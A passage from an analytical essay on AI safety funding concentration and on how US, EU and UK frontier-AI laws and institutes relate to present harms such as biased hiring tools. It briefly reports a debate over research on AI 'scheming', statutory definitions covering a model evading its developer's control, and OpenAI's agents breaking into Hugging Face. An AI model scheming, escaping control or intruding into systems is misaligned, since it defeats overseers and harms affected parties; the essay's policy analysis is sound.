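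A small group of donors with ties to effective altruism funds a good deal of the training in AI safety, so these donors can influence who enters the field as well as which projects continue. One programme they support is ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which pairs new researchers with mentors. It received about 20 times as many applications as three years earlier and became almost as hard to get into as Harvard.

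Evaluators also come from the small group that supplies the developers, the funders and some of the officials. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder used to work at OpenAI and became head of safety at the American government's centre for AI standards. METR's own founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies, and it has hired people who previously worked for Coefficient Giving, Longview and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. People with experience at frontier companies are useful because few others know how the models work, but the overlap creates conflicts of interest. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these conflicts in good faith.

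Outside review is limited too. Many safety researchers publish first on the LessWrong forum or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, where new authors must earn the trust of existing members. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish at ordinary conferences. Some said everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Commercial interests can also be an obstacle inside companies. A former OpenAI employee described lawyers, policy staff and press officers checking papers for anything unflattering, and said most comments from outside the research team were about appearances.

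Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, is the clearest example of how a research monoculture might do harm. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers. Some specialists in language processing complained that newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods because they did not read the mainstream literature. But Google DeepMind, one of the field's main employers, later pulled back from part of its own interpretability work when it lost confidence in the approach, which counts partly against the charge of monoculture.

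Researchers have a similar dispute over "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. One group compared research on scheming with studies from the 1970s in which scientists who hoped to teach apes language read too much into the animals' behavior. The group pointed out that most of the papers claiming to find scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors, most of whom already expected very powerful AI soon. The group took the risk seriously and wanted better experiments. Outsiders are well placed to demand these because they have less reason to expect a particular result.

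Concentrated funding is the clearest sign in AI safety of the kind of monoculture that nuclear history suggests looking for. The field has an unusually dominant funder, and its training and testing organisations get their money from the same few sources. The evidence on standards of proof is more mixed. Ahmed and colleagues described a community that produces knowledge with little peer review, but that does not show that its conclusions are wrong, and its members argue fiercely with one another in public.

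### The case for concentration

Defenders of the arrangement can first argue that donors linked to effective altruism did not drive out other funders. Krueger says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". These donors funded it when hardly anyone else would, and their dominance today partly reflects how early they were.

They can also argue that speed matters. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compares to three years outside frontier AI. Someone who expects dangerous systems within two years has little use for a review that finishes after the model has been replaced. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research rather than waiting for applications, which helps it act quickly. A committee of ten foundations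 with different priorities might have struggled to commit $352 million in a month.

Concentrated funding can also pay for independent scrutiny. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). An organisation that had to raise the same sum from dozens of small grants might not have had the staff ready.

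These are good reasons for having a large, fast funder, but weaker reasons for having only one. A donor can approve a grant in a week and still pay sceptics to check the results afterwards, and quick outside review does not require a journal. Mistakes also matter more when one organisation makes most of the decisions. If ten funders each independently overlook a good idea 60 per cent of the time, the chance that all ten overlook it is about 0.6 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for a single funder. Real funders read the same papers and consult the same people, so the benefit of having ten would be smaller, but not zero.

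### More funders, similar fortunes

The field has begun to broaden. Several funders in the bulletin's table gave nothing in 2025 but expected to make grants in 2026. Manifund, an open platform where individual grantmakers make their own decisions, made 234 grants in 2025 with $6 million, about as many as Coefficient Giving made with hundreds of millions. The Transformative AI Fund accepts applications from anyone at any time, hoping to find projects that nobody thought to ask for. Coefficient Giving has also begun looking for founders to work on unsolved problems "that no one owns" (Coefficient Giving, *Project Tailwind*, 2026).

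Some organisations have also tried to combine safety with other concerns about AI. The Pro-Human AI Coalition includes more than 50 groups and wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty. Its programme covers economic power and control over personal data as well as safety. This is a sign of cooperation, although agreeing on a slogan requires much less commitment than sharing a budget.

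Money from new funders is not necessarily independent of AI companies. Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation hold shares in the companies that safety researchers are supposed to examine. Austin Chen, who set up Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have a large part of their wealth in AI (Chen 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*). Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has projected that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic has since done so. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth.

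This creates two problems. Donors may hesitate to fund work that could lower the value of their own shares, such as a campaign for a halt. There is little evidence that this has happened, and Tallinn openly favours restrictions such as speed limits and off-switches for AI. Many donors could also lose money at the same time. Chen asked colleagues to consider an 80 per cent fall in the value of the leading AI companies within two years, which would reduce a $100 billion fund to $20 billion. Owning shares in a second AI company would offer little protection. One person replied that safety funding would matter much less in such a world. That is plausible if the companies crashed because AI had stopped improving, but not if cheaper competitors had taken their customers and the models were still getting better.

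## What regulation and public institutions show

Laws and public agencies are a better test than grants of whether governments have adopted the frontier safety vision. Grants fund work on the AI risks that donors choose, while a law also binds companies that do not share the concern behind it. Laws and agencies also help to show whether other concerns lost protection in the process, because anyone can read which systems and harms a statute covers.

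### What the texts mean by safety

The White House published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, nearly two months before ChatGPT came out. Its five principles were safe and effective systems, protection from discrimination, data privacy, notice when a system is in use, and access to a human alternative. They applied to any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services, however simple the technology. Under the Blueprint, developers should consult the people a system may affect, test it beforehand and be prepared not to use it. But JD Supra's *White House Publishes Blueprint for AI* points out that the Blueprint was non-binding and was not government policy.

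California's legislature took a much narrower view of safety in SB 1047, which it passed in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. According to a committee analysis for the Assembly, it would also have protected whistleblowers and required operators of computing clusters to check who their customers were.

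Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. These arguments are close to those of people who worry about present harms. He noted, too, that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. But he also wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against curtailing innovation, so concern for the industry may have mattered as much.

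A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do at least one of the following:

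- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The law relies on disclosure and does not set a level of risk at which a developer must stop.

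New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act defines catastrophic risk the same way as California's SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates a supervisory office that the large developers pay for.

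The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for uses and for models. Its *Annex III* lists 25 high-risk uses in eight areas, including exam marking, credit scoring, policing and asylum. Systems are listed by purpose, regardless of the size of the model they use. A different chapter covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), a model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

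The state laws follow the frontier safety vision closely. Both include all the dangerous abilities that Anderljung and colleagues listed in 2023 except persuasive disinformation, and the code that the EU later published for developers of the largest models also includes a close equivalent of that one. The California statute cites companies' own safety frameworks as established best practice, which suggests that the resemblance is more than coincidence, although the legislators may have reached the same list independently.

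### A biased hiring tool under each text

Suppose a small company sells employers a tool that screens job applications. The tool uses a modest model, trained with 10^24 operations, and has learned from past hiring decisions to mark women down. An employer uses it on 10,000 men and 10,000 equally qualified women. It passes 2,000 of the men and 1,200 of the women, so 800 women miss an interview they should have had. The women's pass rate is three-fifths of the men's, while American regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a group's rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's.

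| Text | Status in December 2026 | Main test for coverage | Covers the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Blueprint | Never binding | Effect on rights or opportunities | Yes, without legal force |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed | Very large, expensive model | No |
| California SB 53 | In force | More than 10^26 operations | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | No |
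| EU rules on high-risk uses | Apply from December 2027 | Use in recruitment | Yes, with an exception for older systems |
| EU rules on systemic risk | In force | Presumed above 10^25 operations | No |

The state laws would not cover this harm even if the company rebuilt its tool on the most powerful model available. The model's developer would have to comply with SB 53, but unfair rejections still would not count as a catastrophic risk. Even if a court treated lost wages as lost property and each of the 800 women had lost $50,000, the total would be $40 million, or 4 per cent of the $1 billion threshold. The harm also would not involve a weapon, a listed crime or a loss of control over the model. In Europe, the developer might have to consider the problem, because the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives harmful discrimination at scale as an example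 of systemic risk.

The EU's rules on high-risk uses fit the hiring tool best. Under official guidance from the AI Act Service Desk, even software for shortlisting apprentices counts as high-risk. These rules were due to apply from August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system already on the market by then will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an unmodified version of the tool indefinitely without these rules applying to it.

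European governments gave economic reasons for the delay. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the delay as a step towards "a more competitive European Union", and Orrick says that technical standards were also not ready. The amending law also includes measures that people worried about present harms wanted. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. It also lets more companies process sensitive personal data to check their systems for bias, but does not require them to do so.

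In the United States, the rejected women would have to rely on older law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate, whatever tools they use, and the RAISE Act's duties add to those in other laws rather than replacing them. California also adopted regulations on automated hiring decisions, which took effect on 1 October 2025, two days after Newsom signed SB 53. Later that month he vetoed a broader bill on automated management of workers, the "No Robo Bosses Act", because he thought it would burden businesses that used harmless software. California therefore acted on both kinds of risk, and Newsom vetoed an ambitious bill on each within about a year.

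Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, proposes a law that would cover more of these cases, including the hiring tool. It would require robustness tests, published documentation and secure data handling for any AI system used where safety or people's rights are at stake. But testing whether someone can trick the hiring tool would not reveal that it marks women down, so the law would also need to require a test for bias.

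### How discrimination became a secondary risk in the European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is the clearest case of frontier safety displacing another concern in an official text. Signing the code is voluntary, but regulators presume that companies that follow it are complying with the AI Act.

The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, and its preamble mentions harmful bias. Yet the third draft of the code, in March 2025, left discrimination and privacy off the list of risks that every developer of the largest models would have to assess, according to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT). The draft moved them to an appendix for "potential consideration". In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), campaigners complained that the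 draft now listed fundamental rights only for information, even though an international scientific report on AI safety had included them.

The final code, published that July, kept most of this arrangement. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They should also identify any other systemic risks to public health, safety or fundamental rights. A developer must therefore test whether its model can help with weapons, but has to assess discrimination only if it first decides that the model poses a systemic risk of that kind.

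The drafters could reasonably argue that the AI Act already covers discrimination in hiring, lending and policing through its rules on high-risk uses, and that bias is easier to measure in a finished hiring tool than in a general model that employers could use in many ways. That defence is weaker now that the EU has delayed the high-risk rules while the systemic-risk rules are in force.

It is less clear that the frontier safety vision caused the change. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who has often warned of catastrophe, was among the experts who led the drafting. But the change also gave AI companies the shorter list of duties they wanted, although Meta still refused to sign.

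### Counting state laws

Most American states have done far more about other AI harms than about catastrophe. *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, contrasts the RAISE Act with most other state AI laws and proposals, which focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception. Another law firm, ZwillGen (2025), lists companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions among the subjects of other state bills.

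In the available counts, frontier safety makes up a small share of state AI legislation. The National Conference of State Legislatures reported that 38 states had adopted about 100 AI measures in their 2025 sessions, before California or New York enacted its frontier-safety law. Adding those two laws would make frontier safety about 2 per cent of the total. Ballotpedia, which tracks state politics, found that 47 states had passed a law on deepfakes by mid-2025. Illinois, Nevada and Utah all restricted the use of AI in mental health care that year. In 2024, Illinois and Colorado had passed laws against algorithmic discrimination that cover employment.

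These numbers are good evidence that concern about catastrophe did not stop legislators from acting on present harms. They are a poor measure of how much each law matters, because a law that sets up a study group counts the same as one with million-dollar fines. If 30 states pass the same ban on sexual deepfakes, the total rises by 30, while California's frontier law counts once even though it applies to several of the companies whose models people use everywhere. A law's effect also depends on enforcement. A state with a strong discrimination law but few investigators may protect job applicants less than one that enforces older civil rights laws well.

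### Institutes that stopped using the word "safety"

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, turning the Frontier AI Taskforce into a permanent body. The institute initially planned to test models for societal harms such as bias, as well as for risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

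The British institute is the best evidence that a government has made the frontier safety vision stable. A Conservative government founded it, and the Labour government that followed kept it and its main work. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control, so it had not dropped that problem when it changed its name. But it tests models with the companies' cooperation and cannot block a release. Labour had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, yet its first legislative programme contained no such bill.

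The American institute changed more. The Biden administration set it up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre still tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign AI systems and opposes foreign rules it considers too burdensome for American companies.

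Britain and the United States both continued to test AI models for dangerous abilities after their governments changed and their institutes were renamed, even though officials had little interest in the word "safety". However, Britain removed bias from its institute's remit. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risk, but asked the renamed US centre to assess frontier models for threats to national security.

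The two governments did not drop bias to free money for work on catastrophe, although the change looks like displacement. In Washington, it was part of a wider campaign against diversity policies. In April 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to reduce enforcement of rules against practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. Many biased hiring tools cause harm in this way, but the order applied to human recruiters as well as software and had nothing to do with frontier AI.

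The American centre's legal position is also weak, since a future commerce secretary could close it without asking Congress. A bipartisan proposal in the House would put existing federal AI programmes into law, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026).

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The international AI summits continued but lost their original focus on safety. The first, at Bletchley Park, was called the AI Safety Summit. In May 2024 the Seoul summit added innovation and inclusion to its aims, although 16 companies also promised there to write safety frameworks. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

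India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and organised its work into seven themes. Safe and trusted AI was one of them, and the others included skills, scientific research, access to computing power and economic development.

This sequence is good evidence against a stable international vision of frontier safety. Jasanoff's definition requires a vision to be performed publicly and repeatedly, but the hosts kept changing the vision they presented. The present-harms view gained some recognition, because inclusion and the environment became official subjects. But the hosts in Paris and New Delhi emphasized investment and development much more than the rights of people harmed by AI systems. India's approach in particular resembles South Korea's "atoms for development".

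### Washington's rules and Washington's rivals

Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered both kinds of concern and required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and both concerns lost federal support at the same time.

Since then, the main argument in Washington has been over whether states may regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Child-safety campaigners, AI safety groups and state officials from both parties had opposed the ban. In this case, concern about catastrophe and concern about existing harms reinforced each other, because people with either concern needed states to keep their power to regulate AI.

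On 11 December 2025 Trump told federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). His order singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force AI models to give false answers. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

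Two drafts in Congress come closer to making frontier safety and present harms compete. One is the Great American AI Act, a House draft released in June 2026. It would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports opposition from unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats, though a Democrat, Lori Trahan, had helped to write it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

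In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger version that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while also overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

A bargain of this kind could crowd out other concerns in the strict sense. Supporters of frontier safety would get federal rules, companies would get relief from state laws, and people rejected by hiring tools might lose state protections. The effect would depend on the wording. A freeze on laws about developing AI might leave rules about its use in hiring untouched, but a ban on all state AI laws would not. However, it is mainly companies and the White House that want to override state laws, and they were pushing for this before anyone offered frontier rules in return.

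### Trump's change of tone

Trump's statements about AI shifted back and forth during the autumn of 2026. The Associated Press reported in September that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On 4 October he announced a federal task force on AI, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. Reuters reported that a month later he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

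These statements show that the idea of dangerous, very capable AI had reached a president who had recently dismissed it, but not that he had adopted the frontier safety vision. He put an intelligence official in charge of the task force and made his support for guardrails depend on the race with China. He gave discrimination and surveillance no comparable attention in these remarks. The task force is easy to abandon because it has no law behind it, and two months is too short to judge what it will do.

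### Votes about water and electricity bills

Voters restrained the AI industry more directly than the federal government did. CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centres on ballots in 10 states on 3 November 2026, and nearly all went against the industry. Political Wire reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to the news site Capital B.

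These are present harms, though not the ones that dominate academic work on AI ethics. People could object to a higher electricity bill without a theory of superintelligence or algorithmic bias. The votes show that years of talk about extinction had not made the public indifferent to nearer problems. However, they are weak evidence about the country as a whole, since measures probably reached the ballot mostly where opposition was already strong. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, note that AI was rarely the headline issue in that autumn's congressional campaigns. Like the residents of Buan, the voters could refuse a facility but not set national policy.

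### Displacement, coexistence or a common rival

In most of the law, rules on frontier models coexist with rules on other AI risks. The EU put rules on high-risk uses and rules on powerful models into one statute. California regulated automated hiring and frontier models in the same week, and New York left its other protections in place. A legislature can pass more than one AI law in a session, and the limited attention that critics worry about did not stop these states from doing both.

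There is evidence of displacement, but it is narrower. European drafters made discrimination a secondary risk in their code, and Britain removed bias from its institute's remit. In both cases officials had a short list of priorities and kept catastrophic risks on it. We would expect this if crowding out happens mainly inside specialised bodies, where staff and testing time are limited, and much less in legislatures.

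Competition with China and the pursuit of economic growth explain the largest losses of protection better than belief in an AI catastrophe does. Trump revoked protections against catastrophic and other AI risks at once. The EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses to help its companies compete, and Newsom vetoed bills on both kinds of risk partly to protect innovation.

National security probably explains why testing for dangerous abilities survived in London and Washington when work on bias did not, a difference that a common rival does not explain. Officials who worry about China can easily see a model that helps to make weapons or break into computers as a threat, and they can test for these abilities without slowing most products. They have no such reason to act on a biased hiring tool, and in Washington, opposition to diversity policies discouraged them from doing so. Concern about misuse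 by enemies therefore became the most secure part of the frontier safety vision in government. Governments have done much less about the risk that a company loses control of its own model.

Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and Klaassen and colleagues think this change could bring a federal standard. If Congress passes strict rules for frontier models and abolishes state protections against discrimination in exchange, critics will have their first clear case of crowding out in American law.
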